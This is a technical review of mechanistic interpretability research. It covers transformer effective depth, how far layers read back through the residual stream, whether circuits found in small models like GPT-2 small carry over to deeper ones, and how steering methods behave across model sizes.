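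To test how the residual stream causes low values, Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer character-level model on Shakespeare. They multiplied the stream by a factor $\gamma$ before each sublayer added its output:

$$\hat{h}_l = \gamma h_l + a_l, \qquad h_{l+1} = \gamma \hat{h}_l + m_l.$$

$D_{\text{eff}}/L$ averaged 0.094 with $\gamma = 1$, the ordinary design, and 0.092 with $\gamma = 0.75$. It rose to 0.124 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.268 at $\gamma = 0.25$, but those models learned little more than how often each character occurs. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that carrying the old stream forward contributes to low effective depth, and that avoiding this can conflict with stable training. They ran only two or three models per setting.

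The result for $\gamma = 0.75$ also shows that $D_{\text{eff}}$ is a poor measure of the conditions for long-range reading. Each layer applies the factor twice, so after four layers an old output keeps $0.75^8 \approx 10\%$ of its original size. Later layers might amplify it, but the architecture no longer preserves it automatically the way the ordinary design does. This change hardly affected $D_{\text{eff}}$, and the model still learned to predict the text.

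### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model might have layers that do little on most text but become important for difficult problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped each layer $l$ and measured its effect $e_l$ on later computations, then calculated a *depth score*:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, so it rises if a model relies more on its later layers. The tests used maths problems with five levels of difficulty and questions that required combining different numbers of facts, with 20 examples for each level or number of facts. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of the maths problems or with the number of facts to combine.

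Hu and colleagues also found little difference in effective depth between HellaSwag, GSM8K and the 2024 AIME maths competition. For the 32B base model, the cosine shares were 0.69, 0.73 and 0.73. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than their base models. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models reason better because they write more intermediate steps, not because they do deeper computation for each token.

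*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, the April 2026 study of family stories, reaches a partly different conclusion. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues controlled difficulty by changing the number of relationships, or hops, that a model had to combine. A two-hop story might say that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, then ask how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The longest stories in the main experiment had ten hops. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out without writing intermediate steps.

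In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, correct answers to easier stories began to appear several layers earlier than answers to harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they performed poorly at every difficulty. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and used a looser definition of difficulty. When Curth and colleagues applied similar measures of the stream to their own stories, the effects in pretrained models were small and inconsistent.

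They also replaced one relationship in a story, then restored the original activation at different layers and positions to see when information about the relationship moved to other tokens. In longer stories, this information usually started moving at earlier layers. It also reached the final token earlier on average when the stories were about siblings, but not when the relationships were more varied. Harder problems may therefore make models start combining information at earlier layers, and do not always shift the work towards later ones. A depth score could miss this because using more early layers doesn't raise the score.

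When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the models used more of their layers to combine information, and answers to harder stories appeared later. But the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Changing only the attention weights preserved performance on longer stories. It made no clear difference to when answers appeared, although these models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

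Csordás and colleagues found that models they trained from scratch on maths problems used more depth for later steps of a calculation, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly did not. The lack of adaptive depth in many pretrained models could therefore come from their training rather than their architecture. If the number of hops also changes how far apart the interacting layers are, a horizon measured on ordinary text may be wrong for multi-step problems.

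## Why a circuit found in a 12-layer model may differ in a deeper one

None of these measurements settles whether the horizon is fixed or proportional, but it is possible to work out what a fixed horizon would mean for a circuit found in a small model. The argument that the circuit would change has three premises:

1. The circuit contains a direct connection that spans a large share of the small model's layers.
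2. In a deeper model, the corresponding components are more layers apart.
3. The deeper model's horizon is shorter than that distance.

If all three are true, the deeper model has to pass the signal through extra components or perform the task in another way.

### Counting the steps

Suppose every layer, and the final read-out, can read only the $k$ layers before it. In a model with $L$ layers, a signal from the embedding then needs at least

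$$n = \lceil L/k \rceil$$

steps to reach the read-out, where the brackets mean rounding up. (This counts the embedding as part of layer 0's output.) With a horizon of 20, the read-out of a 12-layer model can read the embedding directly. In a 48-layer model, layer 20 could read the embedding, layer 40 could read layer 20, and the read-out could read layer 40.

| Layers | Steps with a fixed horizon of 20 | Proportional horizon | Steps with that horizon |
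|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 48 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 80 | 4 | 33 | 3 |

Only the 12-layer model can work without intermediate steps if the horizon is fixed, but all three models need the same minimum number of steps if it is proportional. Any model can use more than its minimum.

The same formula applies to a single connection. If two components are $d$ layers apart, the signal takes at least $\lceil d/k \rceil$ steps to travel between them, so at least $\lceil d/k \rceil - 1$ components in between must relay it.

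### The indirect-object circuit

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which Miller and colleagues used to test faithfulness scores, shows which connections would be affected. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it by working backwards from the model's output (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The table shows what its 26 attention heads do in the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from 0.

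| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the next position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
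| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

The next table gives the number of layers each main connection spans. It also shows how many layers each would span if a deeper model kept every head at the same relative depth, and how many relays a fixed horizon of 20 would then require.

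| Connection | Span in 12 layers | Span in 48 layers | Relays | Span in 80 layers | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in layer 0 to name movers | 9–10 | 36–40 | 1 | 60–67 | 2–3 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | 4–8 | 16–32 | 0–1 | 27–53 | 1–2 |
| Previous-token to induction | 1–4 | 4–16 | 0 | 7–27 | 0–1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | 1–3 | 4–12 | 0 | 7–20 | 0 |
| S-inhibition to name movers | 1–3 | 4–12 | 0 | 7–20 | 0 |
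| Name movers to read-out | 2–3 | 8–12 | 0 | 13–20 | 0 |

Most of the complicated part of the circuit would survive in a 48-layer model because its steps are short. The information that "John" is a repeated name goes from previous-token heads to induction heads, then to S-inhibition heads, and then to name movers. But the name "Mary" apparently goes straight from the bottom of the model to the name movers. The deeper model would have to break up this connection, along with those from the duplicate-token heads in layer 0.

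If the proportional horizon is 5 layers in GPT-2 small, the name movers couldn't read "Mary" directly from layer 0 even in that model. If they do read it directly from layer 0, the horizon for this task is at least 9 of the model's 12 layers.

### Testing the premises

The evidence that the name movers read from layer 0 is incomplete. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP and applied the matrices that determine what a name mover copies. When they converted the result into token scores, the name ranked in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So a name mover can copy a name in the form it has after layer 0. But in a normal run, the stream at "Mary" also contains whatever layers 1 to 8 wrote there. If layer 6 wrote a second version of the name, the name mover might rely on that one.

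The connections between heads may also be less direct than they look. Wang and colleagues found them with *path patching*, which replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence with different names. The change can reach a chosen later head only along paths that avoid other attention heads. These paths can still go through MLPs, so a connection from head 0.1 to head 8.6 would count as direct even if it ran through the MLP in layer 4. The model could still do the task with any single MLP after the first knocked out, but not with all of them knocked out. GPT-2 small may already use MLP relays that the circuit leaves out, which would make the spans in the table too long.

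The second premise depends on where the components sit in a deeper model. Qwen 2.5 models match at equal relative depth, which suggests that the distances between components grow with model depth. But the duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads could also all fall within ten neighbouring layers of a deeper model, which would keep their connections short. The names would still enter at the bottom and the prediction would still leave at the top, so the whole route would need as many steps as before.

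The third premise is the least certain. Miller's test on GPT-2 XL did not produce a definite horizon, and a horizon based on average loss can be too short for a rare task such as this one. Supporting the argument therefore requires measuring the horizon on the task itself, which one could do using the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John", which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small.

### Relaying a signal

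Information from an early layer can still reach a later one after the direct path is lost, because a layer in between can read the old signal while it is still readable and write it again.

Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction that represents "Mary". If we ignore normalisation, a layer can amplify the signal by reading how much of $u$ the stream contains and adding a multiple of it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(u^\top h)\,u.$$

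This multiplies the signal by $1+\alpha$. In GPT-2 XL, an old output's share of the stream halves about every 16 layers, so doubling the signal once every 16 layers would be enough to maintain its share. A layer could also write the name in a new direction $v$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(u^\top h)\,v.$$

If the layers after the first MLP change how a name is represented, a later head needs different weights to read it. The copying test, which uses the residual stream after the first MLP, would then give that head a low score even if it copied names perfectly in practice. The test would still work if those layers only amplified the representation.

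Amplification would make different layers write similar vectors, which fits the correlated outputs in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. But layers can also write similar vectors without reading each other's outputs, so the correlations alone don't show relaying.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found more specific evidence. They replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained substitutes made up of features that are active on only a few tokens and often have a recognisable meaning. A *per-layer transcoder* imitates a single MLP. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The imitation of layer $l$'s MLP output is

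$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{j=1}^{l} W_{j \to l}\,a_j,$$

where $a_j$ contains the activations of the features in layer $j$ and $W_{j \to l}$ determines what they write to layer $l$.

Ameisen and colleagues used the features to draw graphs of how a model gets from a prompt to a prediction. The average path from the embeddings to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. The per-layer paths were longer partly because they repeated features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made only of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

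Such a chain would be expected if layers relay a signal, but the shorter graph does not show that later layers read layer 1 directly. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

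The training method favours short paths because it penalises each active feature according to the length of its concatenated output vectors. If a signal appears at the same strength in seven layers, representing it with seven separate features incurs seven penalties. A single cross-layer feature that writes to all seven layers has a concatenated vector only $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ times as long as that of one separate feature, and its penalty is less than 2.6 times as large because the penalty levels off for large values. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a small model that computes a known logical function. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations and still reproduced the model's behaviour.

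The path lengths also can't be converted into a horizon, because a single step in these graphs can pass through any number of attention heads. This happens because the method keeps attention patterns fixed and treats the heads as linear. Path patching instead lets a "direct" connection pass through MLPs, so each method can miss relays that the other would reveal.

Keeping attention fixed also hides why a head attends where it does. For the indirect-object task, such a graph would connect "Mary" to the prediction but leave out the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing the name movers' attention. The graphs are least reliable across many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and the substitute model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

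### Residual networks as ensembles of shallow ones

Turner also uses the step count to argue that a low horizon would be evidence against viewing residual networks as collections of shallow ones. That view comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which points out that a signal can either go through or skip each residual module, so a network with $n$ modules has $2^n$ paths from input to output.

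Their main experiments used an image classifier with 54 modules. Deleting most single modules made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer from a network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. The error rose gradually as they deleted or shuffled more modules, as it would in an ensemble losing members.

Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came through paths of different lengths. Almost all of it came through paths with 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 modules at each step, so that most of the paths in use were of this length. Its error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

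A horizon of $k$ limits how short a path can be. In a network with 54 modules, the shortest path goes through $\lceil 54/k \rceil - 1$ of them, because the last step is the read-out. A horizon of 9 allows paths through as few as 5 modules, and a horizon of 3 allows paths through as few as 17. Only a horizon of 1 or 2 would exclude the whole range of path lengths that Veit and colleagues found important.

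This bound is generous because a short path is possible only if its modules are evenly spaced. If we choose 11 of the 54 modules at random, the longest gap between them averages about 14 modules. A horizon of 5 would cut nearly all of these paths, while a horizon of 25 would leave most intact. Turner's claim is therefore reasonable for very short horizons but weak for moderate ones. In GPT-2 XL, Miller's loss curve fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25, which are too long for the drop to count strongly against the ensemble view.

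Finding that layers read far back wouldn't confirm the view of Veit and colleagues either. They argued that paths through the network don't depend strongly on each other, but a late layer could read two early layers directly and still need both. Their gradient measurements also concern what drives training, which may differ from what a trained network reads.

Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network, with ten parallel functions in each module, that had a 6.42% error rate on a standard image test. A 110-layer network with about as many parameters had a 6.37% error rate. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) argued that a residual network's ensemble of paths changes during training, starting with mostly paths shorter than half the network's depth and then becoming deeper.

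The evidence from language models is mixed. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that intermediate layers depend only loosely on each other, after experiments that shuffled, merged or removed runs of consecutive layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* concludes that language models use depth mostly to average over similar layers, although predicting factual statements in Pythia 12B required two groups of layers with different functions. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly from early layers, could reproduce its most likely predictions. This suggests that information takes fairly short routes from early layers to the output, though the few later components could be relaying it.

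*Functional Depth Is Learned* measures the part of a layer's output that appears only when several layers before it are all present. For groups of six layers in Pythia 410M, this part was initially 0.02 times as large as the whole output of the group's last layer, and 0.98 times as large at the last checkpoint tested. Removing it did more harm than removing a random vector of the same size in every model and for every group size. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that layers are nearly independent. But the groups contained only two to six neighbouring layers, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether layers read from much earlier ones.

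### Which claims are most at risk

If layers read back only a short, fixed number of layers, claims about direct paths are the least likely to hold in a deeper model. For example, "the name movers read the name from layer 0" could be true in GPT-2 small and false in a 48-layer model that performs the task equally well.

A circuit that is complete in a small model may also be incomplete in a deeper one, which may need relays that the small one lacks. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is incomplete even in that model. When they knocked out all three name movers, the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest discrepancy they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference.

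Layer numbers don't transfer well under either kind of horizon. Name mover heads found in layers 9 and 10 of a 12-layer model might be in layers 36 to 40 of a 48-layer model, or they could be somewhere else. The same relative depth is a better place to start searching than the same layer number, but it is still a guess.

Claims about what a head computes from a given input are more likely to hold in a deeper model. A head that attends to a name and copies it can do so whether layer 0 or a relay wrote the name. A deeper model may still lack such a head or use it differently. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a strong direct influence on the output did not attend to the two names. A head's role can be unexpected even within GPT-2 small. Induction heads usually help to predict a repeated token, but in this circuit their output mainly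 gives later heads the position of the first "John".

### Checks before relying on a small-model circuit

The easiest check requires no access to the model's internals. If the circuit depends on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. A deeper model with the same weakness may use a similar method, while one without it may use a different method or have an additional one that corrects the error.

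The next step is to test whether the long connections are direct in the small model. This requires edge patching that keeps the attention heads and MLPs in between at their original outputs. For the name movers, one would replace only what the embedding and layer 0 contribute to their input at "Mary", then measure how much the score difference changes. If it changes little, the name movers probably read a later version of the name, which would mean the small model already has a relay.

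In the deeper model, one should look for heads by what they do and apply the copying test twice, once to the residual stream after the first MLP and once to the residual stream just before the head. If only the second test succeeds, a layer in between has probably rewritten the name. Removing each intermediate layer's contribution from the head's input would help to find that layer, although if several layers rewrite the name, they could compensate for each other. Cutting off the head's access to everything more than $k$ layers back, for increasing $k$, would then show how far back it needs to read for this task.

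The last check is the faithfulness of the proposed circuit, including any relays. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to the method, so the small and the deep model need the same type of ablation and equivalent prompts, with results for individual sentences as well as the average. Knocking out the same groups of heads in the circuit and in the full model can reveal backups that a good average score would not show.

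## Circuit and steering results compared across model sizes

Several studies have carried a result from a small model to a larger one, but they differ in what they count as the same result. Two models can agree at three levels:

- Behaviour: both models give the same kind of answer on a task.
- Algorithm: both models go through the same steps, using the same types of component.
- Components and connections: each component in one model has a counterpart in the other, and the counterparts read from each other in the same way.

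How far back layers read matters mainly at the third level. Suppose a head in layer 7 of a 12-layer model reads directly from a head in layer 3, and a 48-layer model has similar heads in layers 28 and 12. The later head in the deeper model might read the earlier one directly, across 16 layers instead of 4. It might also read a copy written by layer 20, or get the same information from another head of the same type in layer 25. A study that only finds the two types of head and checks that both matter could report the same algorithm in all three cases.

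### The indirect-object task in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared Pythia models, which share a training dataset but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They followed the models over 300 billion tokens of training, testing them on the indirect-object task and three other simple tasks. The other three tested whether a model picks a pronoun that fits a name, an end year that comes after a start year, and a verb that agrees with its subject.

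By the end of training, all the models except the smallest did about equally well on each task. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

To find circuits, Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would change the loss. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Because of the computation required, they limited this part of the study to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

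For the indirect-object task, they also checked whether the models go through the steps that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. They sorted attention heads into types, then measured how much of the influence on each step came from the expected type:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{h \in C} |E(h \to R)|}{\sum_{h} |E(h \to R)|}$$

Here $R$ is the later step, $C$ is the set of heads of the expected type, and $E(h \to R)$ is how much changing what head $h$ sends to $R$ affects the model's answer. For example, one score is the S-inhibition heads' share of all heads' influence on the name movers.

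The scores were generally above 50% in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which have 12 to 32 layers. They were above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and copy-suppression heads act on the prediction. (A copy-suppression head lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text.) The main difference was that the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits.

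This is good evidence that the models share an algorithm, at least in outline. But the formula contains no layer numbers, so the score would stay the same if every S-inhibition head moved ten layers further from the name movers and kept its influence. It would also stay the same if an MLP relayed the signal, because the scores come from path patching, which treats a route through an MLP as direct.

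Tigges and colleagues' method of sorting heads could also hide relays. They counted a head as a name mover if it helped with the task and passed the copying test on more than 10% of names, whereas GPT-2 small's name movers had passed on more than 95%. A head that mostly reads a version of the name rewritten by a later layer would do badly on this test but might still exceed 10%. Comparing copying scores across model sizes would help show whether name movers in deeper models still read names in their early form.

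Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of heads and MLPs in its circuit ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for years. With six model sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for years does. Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads. Relays would also enlarge a circuit, but they would add steps in sequence, whereas sharing a role adds heads in parallel. Counting components can't distinguish between these explanations.

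Each score estimates the importance of a single direct connection in these circuits, so plotting the scores against the number of layers each connection spans could help show whether the horizon is fixed or proportional to depth. If the longest important connections in the 12-layer model span 10 layers, those in the 32-layer model would span about 10 layers with a fixed horizon and about 27 with a proportional one. The plot would have to account for any model having more short connections than long ones.

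### Heads that change roles during training

An algorithm can stay the same while the layers that carry it out change, even during the training of one model. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and they help with the task about years. In Pythia 160M, the main successor head, in layer 5, lost this function towards the end of training. Meanwhile, a head in layer 11 began to behave more like a successor head, and the model's performance on the task didn't decline.

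The change of layer affects which components can use the head's output. A head in layer 5 can pass information to six more layers, while a head in layer 11, the last layer, writes almost directly to the read-out. The model must therefore have changed some of its connections while keeping the same behaviour and type of component.

Name movers changed as well. One head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly lost that role at about 30 billion. The scores for the indirect-object algorithm still stayed stable after the circuit formed. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help explain this, but they did not test the idea.

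### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium. They applied path patching to 1,000 sentences and found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. Their preliminary analysis of GPT-2 large and XL covered only the heads that act on the output.

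The table compares the positions of the steps by listing the layers of the main heads they named alongside those in GPT-2 small.

| Model | Layers | Induction heads | S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Layers from name movers to read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 2–3 |
| Medium | 24 | 6–9 | 12–13 | 14–19 | 5–10 |
| Large | 36 | | | 21–27 | 9–15 |
| XL | 48 | | | 35–39 | 9–13 |

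The name movers that Merullo and colleagues identified in GPT-2 XL are at almost the same relative depth as those in GPT-2 small. In the medium and large models, some come earlier, from about 58% of the way through. The distances still clearly grow with model depth, which supports the second premise of the argument that circuits should change in deeper models.

The heads in the middle steps of the circuit were also farther apart in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. The distance from induction heads to S-inhibition heads went from 1–3 layers to 3–7, and the distance from S-inhibition heads to name movers went from 1–3 layers to 1–7. But Merullo and colleagues also used path patching, so some of these longer connections may run through MLPs.

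The name itself crosses the most layers. If the name movers in GPT-2 XL read a name directly from layer 0, they read back 35 to 39 layers, about three times the depth of GPT-2 small. The analysis of GPT-2 XL does not show whether they do, because it traced only how the heads influence the output, not where they get their information.

GPT-2 medium also differs from GPT-2 small in an important step. Negative name movers in the smaller model lower the score of the correct name, whereas a negative mover in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's score. This head had the largest effect on the answer of any in the circuit, and it received input from a mostly different set of heads than the ordinary name movers. Whether the two models use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

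Depth may not cause this difference. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads, which are closely related to negative movers, also help lower the wrong name's score in Pythia. Pythia 160M has 12 layers, the same as GPT-2 small, so two models of equal depth can use similar heads in opposite ways.

### Using a small-model circuit to correct a larger model

Merullo and colleagues then used the circuit to make a prediction about GPT-2 medium. They gave the model a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. It always named one of the listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

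The circuit for this task shared 25 of its 32 most important heads with the indirect-object circuit. But the S-inhibition heads did not suppress the wrong colours, and the negative mover was almost inactive. Merullo and colleagues forced three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours, as they attend to the wrong name in the indirect-object task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and the name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as the original circuit predicts.

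The circuit from GPT-2 small correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in GPT-2 medium, which is twice as deep. This is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than similar attention patterns would be. However, Merullo and colleagues first had to find the corresponding heads in GPT-2 medium. They also set the heads' attention directly, so the experiment does not show what normally controls it.

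They suspect the model fails without help because of the order of its layers. The heads that collect information about which object the question concerns are mainly in layers 11 and 12, just before or alongside the S-inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. The information may therefore reach the S-inhibition heads too late. A deeper model could have more S-inhibition heads in later layers, so it might succeed with the same algorithm.

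Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest influence on the output in each of the two tasks. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Two random lists would share about 0.1 heads on average in either model, so the overlap in GPT-2 large is well above chance. But ten is a smaller share of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads than of GPT-2 large's 720, and if several heads share a role, the top ten can differ even when longer lists overlap.

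The heads' roles changed less between the two tasks than their rankings did. Five of the ten most influential indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in both tasks, four as name movers and one as a negative mover. So GPT-2 XL seems to use the same type of component for the last step of both tasks, but not always the same individual heads.

Merullo and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 medium performs the year-comparison task. As in an earlier study of GPT-2 small, attention heads found the start year and MLPs did most of the comparison. The MLPs that acted on the output were in layers 17 to 23, the last seven layers. The main steps again reappeared in a model with twice as many layers, although the analysis did not measure how far back the MLPs read.

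### A circuit in an 80-layer model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined whether methods developed on small models would work in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 80 layers. The study used MMLU questions, which the model has to answer with the letter of the right option. Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, and also failed on artificial questions that required no factual knowledge.

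The smaller models therefore had no working circuit to compare with the one in Chinchilla 70B. The methods did work in the larger model, where 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues transferred the activations of all 45 components from one question to another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. They still described their results as noisy and sometimes contradictory.

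One connection in this circuit is too long to fit in GPT-2 small. "Content gatherers" collect information about the right answer at the end of the prompt, and "correct letter" heads use it to choose a letter. The most influential content gatherer is in layer 24, and the correct letter head with the largest direct effect on the output is in layer 40. When Lieberum and colleagues changed what the content gatherer contributed to the input of the correct letter heads, those heads shifted their attention towards a different letter. Their description of the method implies that the signal reached the later heads directly, so at least some layers in Chinchilla 70B read back 16 layers.

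Merullo and colleagues borrowed the term "content gatherer" for the heads in GPT-2 medium that identify the object the question asks about. The main ones are 3 to 8 layers before the heads that copy the colour, a distance of 13% to 33% of the model's depth. The connection in Chinchilla spans 20% of its depth. Similar steps may therefore stay a similar fraction of the model's depth apart, but the two models come from different families and were tested on different tasks.

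Another part of the Chinchilla circuit looks more like a relay. The "correct letter" heads copy a letter such as "B" from its position in the list of answers. Although the embedding at that position already identifies the letter, the signal that these heads could copy grew steadily with depth, and most of it came from many MLPs, mainly those after layer 15.

The MLPs may be rewriting the letter because later layers can't read the embedding from so far away, or they may be adding something new, such as the fact that the letter labels an answer. Researchers would need to measure the rewriting on one task in shallow and deep models from the same family to tell whether depth causes it.

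Chinchilla's correct letter heads appear to look for the item at a certain place in a list. This should work for any labels, but the heads' contribution seems to depend on which labels are used. Lieberum and colleagues isolated the part of the heads' signal that seemed to represent position in the list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, that part recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed not to contribute at all. Two models could therefore both have correct letter heads but fail on different questions, and a comparison using only standard prompts would miss the difference.

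### Steering methods in many models

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. It is simpler to compare across sizes because researchers can apply the same procedure to many models without finding a complete circuit in each one. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models.

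Two of the methods try to replace examples in a prompt with a vector. To make a function vector, researchers show the model examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and add up the average outputs of selected attention heads. A task vector is the entire residual stream at one layer after the model has read such examples. The researchers then give the model a new question without examples and change the stream at one layer:

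$$h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v.$$

Here $v$ is the vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. Function vectors use $\alpha = 1$, which adds the vector to the existing stream, and task vectors use $\alpha = 0$, which replaces the stream.

Da Silva and colleagues tried these methods on 11 tasks in 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given share of the accuracy the model reached after five examples.

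| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | 100% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Function vectors use a strength of 1 and a small number of heads by default. The search for better settings covered strengths from 0.5 to 64 and up to 1,024 heads. Part of the improvement probably comes from scaling the vector to suit the norm of the residual stream, since a vector of a given norm has less influence on a stream with a larger norm. Steering two models with the same strength could therefore fail in one of them merely because their residual stream norms differ.

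The number of heads needed also differed between models. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in the original work on function vectors, performance mostly stopped improving after 10 heads. In Mistral 7B, the method had no effect on the capitals task until it used 128 heads, and performance kept improving up to 512. This is evidence against the assumption that a few heads carry the task information in every model.

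Larger models were not consistently harder to steer. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between failures and the number of layers. The best layer for inserting a vector varied widely between models and tasks. The table reports results from the best layer for each combination, which gave deeper models a small advantage because they had more layers to try.

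Even perfectly consistent steering results would not show how far back layers read, because later layers could produce the same answer whether they read the inserted vector directly or through intermediate layers. A task vector also combines everything the earlier layers have written, so it cannot show which of those layers a later one reads.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring words whose logit-lens probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Its inventors had tested it on Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On questions with one correct option, it raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B from 26% to 32%. Llama 2 7B, which has the same number of layers and the same width, stayed at 29%. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, Llama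 3 stayed at 35%, and Llama 2 fell from 37% to 34%.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers. But in the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low until both rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one did little to help choose between them. The two Llama 7B models show that such a method can stop working even when depth does not change.

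Steering can also be inconsistent within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that steering that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Two models with the same average effect could therefore respond differently to most individual prompts.

### What else changed with depth

None of these studies changed depth alone. The table shows the level of agreement each study tested and the main differences between its models besides depth.

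| Study | Models compared | Level tested | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
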